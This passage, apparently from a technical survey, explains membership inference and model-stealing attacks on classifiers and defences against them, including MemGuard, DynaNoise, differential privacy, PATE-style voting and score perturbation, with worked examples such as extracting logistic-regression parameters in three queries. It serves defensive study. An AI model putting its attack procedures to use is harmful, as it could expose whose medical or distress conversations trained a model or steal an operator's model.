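| Texas hospital discharges | Scores | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Texas hospital discharges | Labels under random changes | 80.3% | 80.3% |
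| Shopping records | Scores | 86.1% | 50.0% |
| Shopping records | Labels under random changes | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Location check-ins | Scores | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| Location check-ins | Labels under random changes | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The score attacks here fell to 50.0% because they were not adapted to MemGuard. MemGuard returns the same answer whenever an input is repeated, but the label attacks ignore the scores and send a different input every time, so MemGuard had no effect on them and they needed no adapting.

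The same problem applies to every label-preserving defence. The paper says that rounding scores, returning only the top few, and prediction purification, a method from Yang and colleagues that rewrites confidence vectors but keeps the label, are all unlikely to resist attacks that use only the label. It also suggests that if a defence appears to push a score-based attacker below the correctness test, it is hiding the evidence from that attacker without removing the leak.

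Hiding the scores does force an attacker to make more queries. On CIFAR-10, measuring the distance to the boundary took about 2,500 queries per record to match the best score-based attack, which needs only one. An attacker with three accounts, each making 100 queries a day, would need more than eight days to test one patient. However, the researchers beat the correctness test by four percentage points with fewer than 100 queries, and they put the cost at about 25 cents per record. They didn't think query limits would stop a determined attacker.

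The accuracy figures warrant caution. The classifiers had small training sets and overfitted badly, because the researchers wanted settings where membership inference was already known to work. The researchers also measured average accuracy, which doesn't show how well an attack works at very low false-positive rates. An attacker would need such rates to say with confidence that a particular person was in the training data, and Carlini and colleagues later noted that label-only attacks might or might not succeed at them.

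Measures against overfitting can also help an attacker. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on shifted copies of each image, accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the score-based attack got weaker. But a label-only attacker who queried the same shifts did better than before, because the classifier had learned each training image in every position. The researchers included every shift in every round of training to show the worst case, so ordinary training should reveal less. Jebreel and colleagues found that a broader mix of measures weakened LiRA, but they didn't test label-only attacks. An operator who relies on such measures should test them against both score-based and label-only attacks.

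### Rounding

Rounding began as a defence against model inversion, a different attack in which the attacker uses a classifier's answers to work out unknown parts of an input, such as a missing entry in someone's record. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues described a version that exploited confidence scores, and they suggested rounding the scores as a simple countermeasure. Rounding should hinder an attacker who searches by following small changes in a score, since it removes most of those changes.

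Rounding a classifier's scores does not necessarily hide who was in its training data. The MemGuard experiments tested this incidentally, because one of the attacks rounded every score to one decimal before using it. Rounding made essentially no difference to the attack's accuracy on the undefended classifiers, which was 72.9%, 69.2% and 63.0% on the three datasets, compared with 73.0%, 68.9% and 62.9% for the same attack with full scores.

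Rounding should weaken LiRA more, because LiRA depends on differences such as that between 0.99 and 0.9999. These scores become 4.6 and 9.2 when converted to log-odds, but both round to 1.0. Rounding may therefore protect some of the records that only LiRA can pick out, at least until the attacker switches to an attack that uses only the predicted labels.

### Neighborhood Blending

Two defences from 2026 still modify the scores. One, *Neighborhood Blending* (Zafar, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), replaces a record's scores with the average scores of similar training records. For the example lesion, the system would find similar training photographs that the classifier also labels "mole" and return the average of their confidence vectors. If mole has the highest score in every vector, it also has the highest average, so the label can't change.

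The system draws photographs at random, in a way that favours similar ones and limits how much any one training record can affect the choice. Taking the closest photographs would make the choice predictable, and a photograph from the training set would always be its own closest match. The running service needs access to the training data, or something derived from it, so a clinic would have another copy of its patient records to protect. MemGuard doesn't require this access once its defence classifier is ready.

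The attacker in this study can make unlimited queries, can adapt them to earlier answers, and knows that some defence is in place. Zafar and colleagues report attack accuracies of 49.7% on the location records and 49.4% on the Texas records, and compare these with the 69.1% and 74.2% that Song and Mittal report for MemGuard.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that Neighborhood Blending never changes a label. The correctness test uses only labels, so Neighborhood Blending can't affect it, and the test was right 74.2% of the time on the Texas classifier in Song and Mittal's study. An attacker's accuracy could be limited to 49.4% only if the new classifier was about as accurate on new records as on its training records, or if the comparison left out the correctness test. In either case, the result doesn't show that Neighborhood Blending would have protected the classifier on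 which MemGuard failed. It also shouldn't affect attackers who measure distance to the boundary, since they too use only labels.

### DynaNoise

*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (Forough and Haddadi, 2026) proposes DynaNoise, which adds random noise to the logits and varies the amount from query to query. It estimates the risk of each query from its entropy, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The example lesion's vector has an entropy of 0.88, while a confident answer such as (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.17. DynaNoise adds more noise to the queries it rates as riskier, and less to the others to avoid spoiling answers that reveal little. It then smooths the result.

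Entropy is an imperfect guide to risk, though. The two moles in the LiRA example both scored 0.95. If their other scores also matched, they would have the same entropy and receive the same amount of noise, even though only the unusual mole was exposed. To tell them apart, the defender would need to know how the classifier would have scored each photograph without training on it.

Forough and Haddadi report that DynaNoise greatly reduces attack success with little loss of accuracy on two image datasets and one text dataset, in tests that included the LiRA attack. They acknowledge that it doesn't address attackers who use only labels. They also assume that the service forbids identical queries or rarely receives them, because an attacker could average the answers and recover something close to the true logits. They suggest storing the first answer and returning it when the query is repeated.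 They don't specify in their threat model whether the attacker knows about the noise.

An attacker may be able to average out much of the noise even if identical queries are banned. The version of LiRA that Jebreel and colleagues used sends 18 variants of each image, made by flipping it and shifting it by two pixels. If each variant gets its own noise, averaging the 18 results would cut the noise to about a quarter. The gain may be smaller in practice because the shifted images have slightly different true scores.

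### Safety classifiers

Chatbot operators use safety classifiers to flag harmful requests and, increasingly, users in distress. Training a classifier to recognise a crisis requires real examples, which may come from vulnerable people. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, a study from May 2026, tested whether such classifiers reveal whose conversations they were trained on. The researchers built their own classifiers from open language models and public data, including conversations where people sought emotional support.

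Their attacker sends a complete conversation, reads the scores, and compares them with those from a second classifier trained on similar data:

log p_target − log p_reference

Both terms use the score for the conversation's correct class. This attack is a simplified LiRA with one reference model instead of hundreds. If the target model is much more confident than the reference model, the target was probably trained on that conversation. In the main result, an attacker recovered 19% of the conversations that a classifier had flagged as showing distress, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

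The risk to a user depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate conversations were in the training set. The attacker would correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, so each flagged conversation would have less than a 4% chance of being a member. But if the attacker had a single conversation and already thought it 50% likely to be a member, a positive result would raise that to 79%. The greatest danger is therefore from someone with a particular target, such as an abusive partner or an employer who has obtained a transcript.

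The abstract attributes the 19% to the paper's new method, which concentrates on ambiguous conversations. The attacker uses a third classifier to find the examples that are hardest to label, and assumes that the target has memorised any that it labels confidently. However, the detailed results give 18.9% for the ordinary attack on one of the Llama models, so the new method doesn't seem to explain that figure. The method did help against a classifier that screens posts for depression, where it raised the attack's AUC from between 0.61 and 0.65 to 0.87. That test used only 20 examples per label, so the exact number is uncertain, but the idea is consistent with what Carlini and colleagues found about unusual images.

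The researchers added Laplace noise to the logits as a defence. At scales up to 0.1, the attack's AUC fell by 2 to 5 percentage points and the classifiers lost less than 1 point of accuracy. At a scale of 0.5, the AUC for the smallest Llama model fell from 0.87 to 0.70, a worthwhile reduction but still well above the 0.5 of random guessing.

These results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the noise and doesn't repeat queries. The researchers drew the noise 50 times to get steady measurements, but they never let the attacker combine the draws. If a service added fresh noise to each answer, an attacker could average 25 answers to the same query at a scale of 0.5 and be left with about as much noise as in a single answer at a scale of 0.1. At that scale, the attack had lost no more than 5 points.

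The paper also identifies duplicated training examples as a cause that operators can remove. Distress conversations are scarce, so a company might copy the ones it has to balance the training set. Using each example twice raised the attack's AUC on ambiguous conversations by 0.11, and using it four times raised it by 0.14. Adding paraphrases written by a language model instead lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.10 compared with no copying, and the classifier was more accurate than without the extra examples. Adding paraphrases requires retraining, but unlike output noise it improved both privacy and accuracy.

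An operator may not need noise at all, since a chatbot's users normally have no use for the classifier's scores. Withholding the scores would force an attacker to use only the labels. This study did not test a label-only attack on a safety classifier, so it would be sensible to try one before relying on label-only output.

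## Noise with a mathematical privacy guarantee

The tests of logit noise on safety classifiers can't rule out that a better attack would have succeeded far more often. Differential privacy puts a proven limit on what any attacker can learn about one training record, even an attacker who uses only labels or knows exactly how the defence works. But the operator usually has to add a lot of noise or strictly limit the number of answers.

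### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose two sets of training data, D and D′, differ in a single record. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If δ is zero, one record can't make any output more than e^ε times as likely. A positive δ allows a small probability of breaking that limit. But δ should be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a method that published one randomly chosen patient's record in full would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

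When δ is zero, the outputs can multiply a membership inference attacker's odds that a record was in the training data by at most e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | A suspicion of 1% can rise to | A suspicion of 50% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 485 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In the LiRA example, one score for the unusual mole raised the attacker's suspicion of membership from 1% to about 17%. With ε = 1, no output could raise it above 2.7%. The limit also applies to an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the predicted label is correct, an attack MemGuard could not prevent.

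These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve less. But the guarantee at the bottom of the table offers almost no protection, and *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) reports that organisations often deploy differential privacy with a large ε, sometimes as high as 20. Calling a system "differentially private" therefore means little without stating the value of ε.

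The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a patient has five photographs in the training data and the clinic guarantees ε = 1 for each photograph, the guarantee for the patient is weaker, at ε = 5.

Differential privacy protects people in the training data, not the person who sends a query. If a health app recommends insulin, someone who sees the recommendation and knows the user's age and height may be able to narrow down the user's body mass index. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Robust Privacy* by classifying many noisy copies of the input, so that a range of similar inputs provably gets the same label. Against an attack that reconstructs faces from a classifier's answers, the method also reduced the success rate from 73% to 4%. They don't offer the method as a replacement for private training, which limits what a model memorises about each record.

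### The post-processing rule

Anything computed from a differentially private output is just as private as that output, provided the computation doesn't use the private data again. An attacker therefore can't weaken the guarantee by analysing the answer. The operator can also adjust a noisy score, for instance by rounding it or moving it back into the range from 0 to 1, without reducing privacy.

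Rounding and MemGuard are also post-processing, but the post-processing rule gives them no privacy guarantee because they start from an unprotected score.

The rule also means that returning a stored answer to a repeated query causes no further privacy loss. But if even one pixel has changed, the service has to query the private model again, and that counts as a new answer.

### Protecting the predictions instead of the model

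DP-SGD makes the training private. Dwork and Feldman (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*, asked whether protecting only the predictions would require less overhead when users never see the model. Their definition requires the whole exchange between an attacker and the model to be differentially private with respect to the training data, even if the attacker can send any sequence of queries and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. The model itself needs no protection as long as nobody obtains it.

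In theory, private prediction can need far less data than private training. Suppose a classifier only has to learn a cutoff, such as the level in a blood test above which a disease is likely. If the test has N possible values, private training with δ = 0 needs a number of examples that grows with log N, and if the scale is continuous, such training is impossible. Dwork and Feldman give a private prediction method whose data requirement doesn't depend on N.

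They also prove that private prediction limits overfitting. On average, the error on new records is at most e^ε times the error on the training records, or 1.11 times at ε = 0.1. This limits the difference between members and non-members that membership inference exploits.

### Randomised response

Survey researchers invented randomised response so that people could answer embarrassing questions without revealing their true answers. It is also the simplest way to release a label privately. If a version of the lesion classifier outputs only "refer" or "don't refer", the operator releases the model's label with probability p and the opposite label otherwise.

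In the worst case, one training record decides which label the model gives. Adding that record then changes the probability of releasing "refer" from 1 − p to p, so the guarantee requires

p / (1 − p) = e^ε, or p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, this gives p = 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731, so the released label matches the model's own only 73% of the time. If the model classifies 95% of lesions correctly, the released label is correct for 71% of them. At ε = 0.1, p is 0.525, barely better than a coin toss.

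*Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference* (Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz, 2021) tested a version for more than two classes. It keeps the model's label with probability 0.75 and otherwise picks one of the other classes at random. With C classes, ε is ln(3(C − 1)), which is 2.2 for the four-class lesion classifier and 5.7 for a hundred classes.

The attacker sent 100 slightly altered copies of each record and counted the labels. On location check-ins, randomised response reduced the attack's AUC from 0.89 to 0.80, while DP-SGD reduced it to 0.61. On CIFAR-100, the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.61 with randomised response and to 0.51 with DP-SGD. DP-SGD also preserved more of the classifier's accuracy, since the researchers set it to keep at least 80%, while randomised response lost about a quarter.

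The number of queries partly explains this. For the location data, ε is about 4.5 for one answer but about 447 in total for 100 answers with fresh randomness, which is too large to give any meaningful privacy guarantee.

### Adding noise to votes

Randomised response wastes accuracy because it assumes that any single record could decide the label. An operator can do better by organising the training so that no record has that much influence:

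1. Divide the training records into, say, 250 groups, with all of one patient's photographs in the same group.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on each group.
3. For each query, count how many of the 250 classifiers vote for each class.
4. Add independent Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count.
5. Release the class with the highest noisy count, and nothing else.

Each patient's photographs affect only one classifier, so they can change only one vote. Moving a vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, for a total change of 2. With Laplace noise of scale b, this can change the probability of any set of noisy counts by a factor of at most e^(2/b). Setting b to 2/ε makes that bound e^ε. Picking the winner uses only the noisy counts, so by the post-processing rule it preserves the privacy guarantee.

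At ε = 0.1 the noise has a scale of 20 votes. The table applies the same noise to two lesions.

| | Clear majority | Close vote |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "don't refer" | 230 | 128 |
| Votes for "refer" | 20 | 122 |
| Noise added | −14 and +31 | −14 and +31 |
| Noisy counts | 216 and 51 | 114 and 153 |
| Released label | Don't refer | Refer |
| Chance that noise changes the label | About 1 in 12,000 | 43% |

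The patient gets an almost certain answer for the clear majority, at a privacy level where randomised response would be close to useless, but the label for the close vote is little better than a coin toss. Dwork and Feldman's own version picks each label with a probability that rises exponentially with its votes, and it gives almost the same odds for the close vote.

The main drawback is that each classifier sees very little data. A clinic with 10,000 photographs could give each of its 250 classifiers only 40. Dwork and Feldman prove that voting needs close to the minimum amount of data when some rule of the chosen type fits the data perfectly, which is rare with medical data. When no rule fits perfectly, the separate classifiers disagree more often, and majority voting can even reduce accuracy. For this case, Dwork and Feldman average the predictions, add noise, and use the result as the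 probability of answering "refer". The amount of data their analysis requires grows with the inverse cube of the extra error, so halving that error takes about eight times as many records.

### How answers use up the guarantee

Each answer reveals a little more about the training data. The simplest way to keep count is to add up the epsilons, so 1,000 answers at ε = 0.1 give a total of 100. A more careful calculation, called advanced composition, uses the fact that the information from separate answers partly cancels out, as random steps to the left and right do. For k answers, the total is

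ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

With δ at one in 100,000, the first term is 15.2 and the second is 10.5, so the total is about 26. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (Yan, 2026) uses a tighter formula that divides the second term by e^ε + 1, which lowers the total to about 20. That is still at the bottom of the first table, where the guarantee offers almost no protection. A dermatologist who submits 40 photographs a day would reach that total in 25 days.

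Suppose the clinic wanted a total of ε = 1 for those 1,000 answers. By the tighter formula, each answer could use only about 0.0065, and the noise would have a scale of about 310 votes, when there are only 250 classifiers. Even the vote of 230 to 20 would come out wrong about 34% of the time. The clinic would need far more classifiers, and far more patients to train them on. (For fewer than about 25 answers, simple addition gives the lower total, so an operator should calculate both.)

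The total privacy loss must count the answers given to everyone who might share them. The attacker with three accounts and a query budget of 9,000 could alone raise it to about 90 at ε = 0.1 per answer. Once the service has used up its allowance, it must stop answering or switch to a model that never used the private data.

A service can use less of its privacy budget by counting a smaller privacy loss for queries on which the classifiers clearly agree. PATE, a widely used voting system from 2016, does this. Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram (2024), in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models*, point out that this privacy loss depends on the votes, which depend on the private data. If the service stops when its budget runs out, the moment at which it stops also reveals something about that data.

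In PATE, the operator can also use the noisy votes to label a fixed set of public photographs, then train a new "student" classifier on them. Under the post-processing rule, the student can answer any number of queries without further privacy loss, so the operator no longer has to count them. An operator with a good supply of public, unlabelled photographs should probably do this instead of answering users with noisy votes directly.

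In Yan's method, only close votes count toward the privacy loss, and the method limits how many there can be. When about half the classifiers vote each way, the service guesses a label at random and from then on considers only rules that agree with the guess. After enough close votes, the remaining rules agree on every later query. The data needed to answer T queries therefore grows with a power of log T instead of with √T.

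This result is theoretical and far from being useful to a clinic. The power is 3.5, so ignoring constants, the new requirement falls below the old one only at around two billion queries. The general version also assumes that the attacker fixes all queries in advance. For attackers who adapt their queries to earlier answers, as most in the previous sections do, Yan proves the result only for classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary.

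### Is it better to train privately?

Predictions from a privately trained model do not use up a privacy budget. The model's parameters are themselves a differentially private output, so the post-processing rule covers every prediction. The operator could even publish the model without weakening the guarantee.

van der Maaten and Hannun (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, compared the two approaches by experiment. They tested three private training methods, including DP-SGD, and two private prediction methods. One of these was Dwork and Feldman's vote, and the other added noise to the logits. They used simple linear models on handwritten digits and a deep network on CIFAR-10.

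Private training was the more accurate approach in a wide range of settings. On the digits, with 100 queries answered and δ = 1/100,000, DP-SGD was the most accurate method, and adding noise to the logits did badly throughout. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, DP-SGD became more accurate than voting once the service had to answer about five queries. Even at ε = 5, however, the best private model was at least 30% less accurate than the same network without privacy, which classified 86.6% of new images correctly.

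Voting did better in some settings:

- **Few answers.** With δ = 0 and ε = 1 on the digits, voting was ahead until the service had to answer about 80 queries. On CIFAR-10 it led when there were few queries and ε was large.
- **No allowance for failure.** DP-SGD can't provide a guarantee with δ = 0. With 100 answers, voting beat the other methods at most values of ε.
- **Small training sets.** This is surprising, since voting divides the data among many models. The researchers attribute it to averaging, which reduces overfitting.

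Voting also works with any kind of classifier, including decision trees, because it uses only their predictions. For a service that answers thousands of queries, though, private training looks better in these experiments. Van der Maaten and Hannun suspected that much of the difference came from crude accounting, which counts the privacy loss from every answer as if it were a worst case.

Flemings and colleagues later found that their private prediction system, PMixED, outperformed DP-SGD at ε = 8 on two large text collections. PMixED divides private text among several language models. For each word, it mixes each model's probabilities with those of a public model until the mixture is close enough to the public model's probabilities, then averages the mixtures and draws the next word at random from the average. This random draw, which a chatbot makes anyway, replaces added noise. An earlier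 method that mixed a language model's probabilities with a uniform distribution needed an ε of about 60 to be useful.

A clinic could not easily use PMixED for diagnosis, because the method draws its output at random. People accept some randomness in a chatbot's choice of words, but a doctor would not accept it in a diagnosis. PMixED also requires a public model that is already quite good at the task.

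### Less noise for stable predictions

Voting methods train hundreds of models to limit the influence of each record. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a single model and calculates how much a particular prediction could depend on a few records.

The usual approach sets the noise by global sensitivity, the largest change that one record could cause in any possible dataset. If "refer" is 1 and "don't refer" is 0, the global sensitivity is 1. The operator adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε and releases "refer" if the result is above 0.5. At ε = 1, the noise flips the label about 30% of the time.

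For most photographs, changing any one record in the clinic's actual data would not change the label, so the local sensitivity is zero. Releasing those labels without noise can still leak information, because if changing one record caused the noise to appear or disappear, the amount of noise would reveal whether that record was there. Smooth sensitivity avoids this by reducing the noise gradually as the number of records needed to change the label goes up.

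*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker et al., 2025) gives a simple version for two classes. If changing any n records provably leaves the label the same, the smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βn), where β = ε/6. The operator adds noise with scale 6e^(−βn)/ε from a Cauchy distribution, which has very long tails. The results at ε = 1 are as follows.

| Records that can change without changing the label | Smooth sensitivity | Noise scale | Chance of the wrong label |
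|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.036 | 0.21 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.00024 | 0.0014 | 0.09% |

The method does worse than ordinary Laplace noise until the label would stay the same after changes to about 13 records, then quickly becomes much better. Sosnin and colleagues found no improvement in sensitivity along the boundary between classes, but bounds several orders of magnitude lower further away. As with voting, borderline patients get the least reliable answers.

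The difficult part is proving that a label would stay the same if n records changed, since nobody can retrain the model on every possible dataset. Wicker and colleagues instead track the lowest and highest value that each parameter could reach during training. They first clip each record's contribution to an update to between −γ and γ for every parameter. Replacing 10 records in a batch of 5,000 can then shift the average update by at most 20γ/5,000, or 0.004γ, in the first step. The range widens at each later step, because a change in the parameters also alters the contributions of the other records.

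Training ends with a range for every parameter. The service runs the photograph through the range of possible models at once, and if all of them must give the same label, the proof is complete. Each value of n needs its own training run, which takes two to four times as long as ordinary training. Fewer than ten runs are usually enough.

Wicker and colleagues tested this on retinal scans. They trained a network on scans they treated as public, then retrained its final layers on 7,754 private scans showing drusen, a type of deposit the network had not seen before. For small values of n, they proved that well over 90% of test labels would stay the same. The classifier stayed accurate at values of ε up to ten times smaller than global sensitivity allowed. In a second test, on film reviews, some labels would stay the same even if as many as 50 records changed.

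The retinal result depended heavily on the clipping limit. Accuracy on drusen ranged from about 60% to 86%, and tighter clipping made more labels provable but lowered accuracy. Longer training also weakened the proofs. Both tests used two classes and retrained only a small part of the system, so they don't show that the method would work for a large network trained from scratch on private data. The main comparison was with global sensitivity, which is a weak baseline. The privacy loss from each answer still adds up as before.

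*Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, September 2026) extended the approach. For predictions of a number, such as a house price, Ghitu and Wicker report an improvement of several orders of magnitude over PATE. They also use the calculated ranges to set the noise during training, which protects the model itself. On handwritten digits and film reviews, this outperformed DP-SGD at small values of ε when both used the same batch size and learning rate. DP-SGD might do better with its own settings, so the comparison may favour the new method. Ghitu and Wicker also acknowledge that their bounds apply to fewer kinds of model. The result is still promising for an operator who can retrain, because a private model has no limit on queries.

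### Why noise chosen by hand has no guarantee

To set the noise for a given ε, an operator must first know the most that one record could change the output. For some simple models there is a formula. Van der Maaten and Hannun show that in a regularised linear classifier, replacing one record can shift the logits by a distance of at most

2√2 / (Nλ)

where N is the number of training records and λ is the strength of the regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. (The inputs must also have a length of at most 1.) With 10,000 records and λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.028. For one answer at ε = 1 with four classes, the noise then has an average length of 0.11, which is small beside the margin of 0.8 in the lesion example. For 100 answers with the same total ε, it has an average length of 11. This helps to explain why adding noise to the logits did so badly in their experiments.

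The proof requires a linear model and a training problem with a single best solution. Deep networks meet neither condition, so van der Maaten and Hannun could not include this method in their CIFAR-10 tests.

An operator can still add Laplace noise of scale 0.5 to a deep network's logits, as the researchers did with safety classifiers, but can't work out an ε for it. The unusual mole's converted score averaged 0.5 without its record in the training data and 3.0 with it. If adding the record moved the score by exactly 2.5, the ε for one answer would be at least 2.5/0.5 = 5. But some other record might move the score by 10, and a guarantee must cover every record the operator might have had, not just the ones it has and can measure.

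Varying the noise from query to query makes this harder. DynaNoise sets the amount of noise according to how spread out the scores are, and the scores depend on the training data. The amount of noise can therefore reveal something about the data, which is the problem smooth sensitivity was designed to solve.

Noise chosen by hand may still weaken real attacks, and a product that uses it may be worth having, but buyers need to be able to distinguish it from noise with a guarantee. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database, and its guidance on such claims is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). A classifier's buyer should ask for ε and δ over the total number of answers, and whether they apply to a record or a person. The vendor should also be able to explain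 how it proved the limit on one record's influence. If it can only show that the noise defeated the attacks it tried, the product isn't differentially private.

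## Making a model harder to copy

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training records, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an algorithm that ignores its training data and sets every parameter to zero. The resulting model is perfectly private, but an attacker could recover all of its parameters with a few queries. An operator who wants to keep the model secret needs other defences, and most of them only make copying harder.

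### Copying a simple model in three queries

Suppose the clinic also has a very simple classifier that uses two measurements: the lesion's width in millimetres (x₁) and a rating of its irregularity from 0 to 10 (x₂). It is a logistic regression, which gives the probability that the patient needs a referral as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

The attacker knows this formula but not the parameters, which are w₁ = 0.3, w₂ = 0.5 and b = −4. Converting the score to log-odds removes the curve:

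log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Each exact score therefore gives the attacker one linear equation, and three equations are enough to find three unknowns.

| Width, irregularity | Score returned | Log-odds | Parameter found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.017986 | −4 | b = −4 |
| 10, 0 | 0.268941 | −1 | w₁ = 0.3 |
| 0, 10 | 0.731059 | 1 | w₂ = 0.5 |

(No lesion has a width of zero, but any three points that don't lie on one line would work.)

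Copying a model with d features by solving equations takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied a range of two-class models this way with 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They also copied a ten-class model they had trained on Amazon's service, using 650 queries in 70 seconds. The equations for a small neural network with 2,225 parameters cannot be solved directly, so they trained the copy in the usual way. After 11,125 queries, it agreed with the original on 99.96% of test records.

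Copying a model can also let an attacker breach privacy with fewer queries. An earlier attack needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one person's face from a face recognition model. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries and could then reconstruct the faces of all 40 people from the copy. This took about a twentieth of the queries that 40 separate attacks would have needed.

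### What rounding changes

If the clinic rounds the three scores to two decimals, the attacker receives 0.02, 0.27 and 0.73. Solving the same equations gives w₁ = 0.290, w₂ = 0.489 and b = −3.89. For a lesion with an irregularity of 0, the copy would start to recommend referral at a width of 13.4 mm instead of 13.3 mm.

Rounding to one decimal turns the first score into 0.0, which has no usable log-odds. But the attacker can search for the width at which the returned score changes from 0.2 to 0.3, because the true score there is exactly 0.25. By halving the search range with each query, the attacker finds that width to within 0.01 mm in 11 queries. Three such searches recover all the parameters, so coarse rounding raises the number of queries needed from three to about 30.

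Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack on multi-class logistic models. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels.

Rounding worked better for decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. All inputs that reach the same end point get the same score, so the attacker can use the score to recognise that end point. Rounding can give different end points the same score. For most of the classification trees tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack, though for two trees it had no effect until scores were rounded to two decimals.

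### What labels alone give away

With label-only output, the attacker can still search for the boundary between "refer" and "don't refer". In the two-feature model it crosses the width axis at 13.33 and the irregularity axis at 8, and finding both points takes about 21 queries. They show that

13.33 w₁ = 8 w₂ = −b

This determines the ratios between the parameters but not their overall size, so the attacker can copy every decision without knowing the scores. For example, the parameters (0.3, 0.5, −4) and (0.6, 1.0, −8) give every lesion the same label, but a lesion that scores 0.73 with the first set scores 0.88 with the second.

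For larger models, Tramèr and colleagues needed 20 to 100 times as many queries when they had only labels.

| Model | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, two classes | 41 | 2,050 |
| Logistic, several classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Neural network, 20 hidden units | 5,410 | 108,200 |

The label-only copies of the neural networks agreed with the originals on about 99% of test records. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, such a copy would have cost about $54. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that this would be cheaper for an attacker than paying for the service.

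### Exact copies and working substitutes

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes stealing a model's parameters from stealing its functionality. An attacker who wants the functionality only needs a substitute that gives similar answers, even if its parameters are completely different.

Even an exact copy of a network may have different weights from the original, because some changes to the weights don't affect the network's outputs. In ReLU networks, which most of these attacks target, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the outputs the same. No set of queries could therefore reveal which version the operator has.

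Building a substitute is much easier. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) trained substitutes on the answers of undefended classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the original was 94.0% accurate. The substitute reached 91.0% when the attacker's photographs showed the same kinds of object and 89.8% when they showed other things. On CIFAR-100, the original was 75.0% accurate and the substitutes reached 64.5% and 55.5% respectively, so a lack of suitable photographs reduced the substitute's accuracy much more on this harder task.

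### Crafted scores that spoil the copy

To hinder copying, a defender can craft scores that make bad training material for a substitute but still look reasonable to other users.

**Deceptive scores.** Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, replace each true score y with

ŷ = α [y − β(s(γ s⁻¹(y)) − ½)]

Here s⁻¹ converts a score to log-odds and s converts log-odds back to a score. β sets the strength of the change, γ sets its shape, and α rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, the vector for the example lesion changes from (0.640, 0.288, 0.053, 0.019) to (0.455, 0.248, 0.144, 0.154). Mole still has the highest score, but "other" now scores higher than keratosis. The formula is hard to reverse because different true scores can produce the same result. For example, 0.019 and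 0.097 both become 0.207 before rescaling.

On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the copy's agreement with the original from 82% to 40% after 19,200 queries. The defended classifier's accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, but it gave a different label from the undefended version on 15% of images.

In **prediction poisoning** (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020), the defender alters the classifier's scores to disrupt the training of a copy. Each training example pushes a network's parameters in some direction, and the defender chooses scores that push the copy's parameters at the widest possible angle from the direction the true scores would. The defender can't see the attacker's network, so it calculates these directions on a substitute network. Mazeika and colleagues call the defence strong but very slow, because the amount of computation grows with the number of classes.

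**Adaptive misinformation** (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2020) defends against attackers who lack suitable photographs. A detector looks for unusual queries, and the service mixes the classifier's scores for them with those of a second network trained to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues say that this can make a copy substantially worse while ordinary users keep good accuracy. However, a patient with a rare condition may also send an unusual photograph, and would then get a deliberately wrong answer.

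**Gradient redirection.** Mazeika and colleagues push the copy in a direction that the defender chooses. For each query, the defence solves this problem:

maximise ⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩

subject to Σ ỹ_i = 1, ỹ_i ≥ 0 and Σ |ỹ_i − y_i| ≤ ε

The true probability vector is y and the released one is ỹ. Each row of G is one class's contribution to the update of the stand-in network's parameters, so Gᵀỹ is the total update from the released scores. The objective measures how strongly this update moves the parameters in the chosen direction z. The first two constraints keep ỹ a valid set of probabilities, and the third limits the total change to ε.

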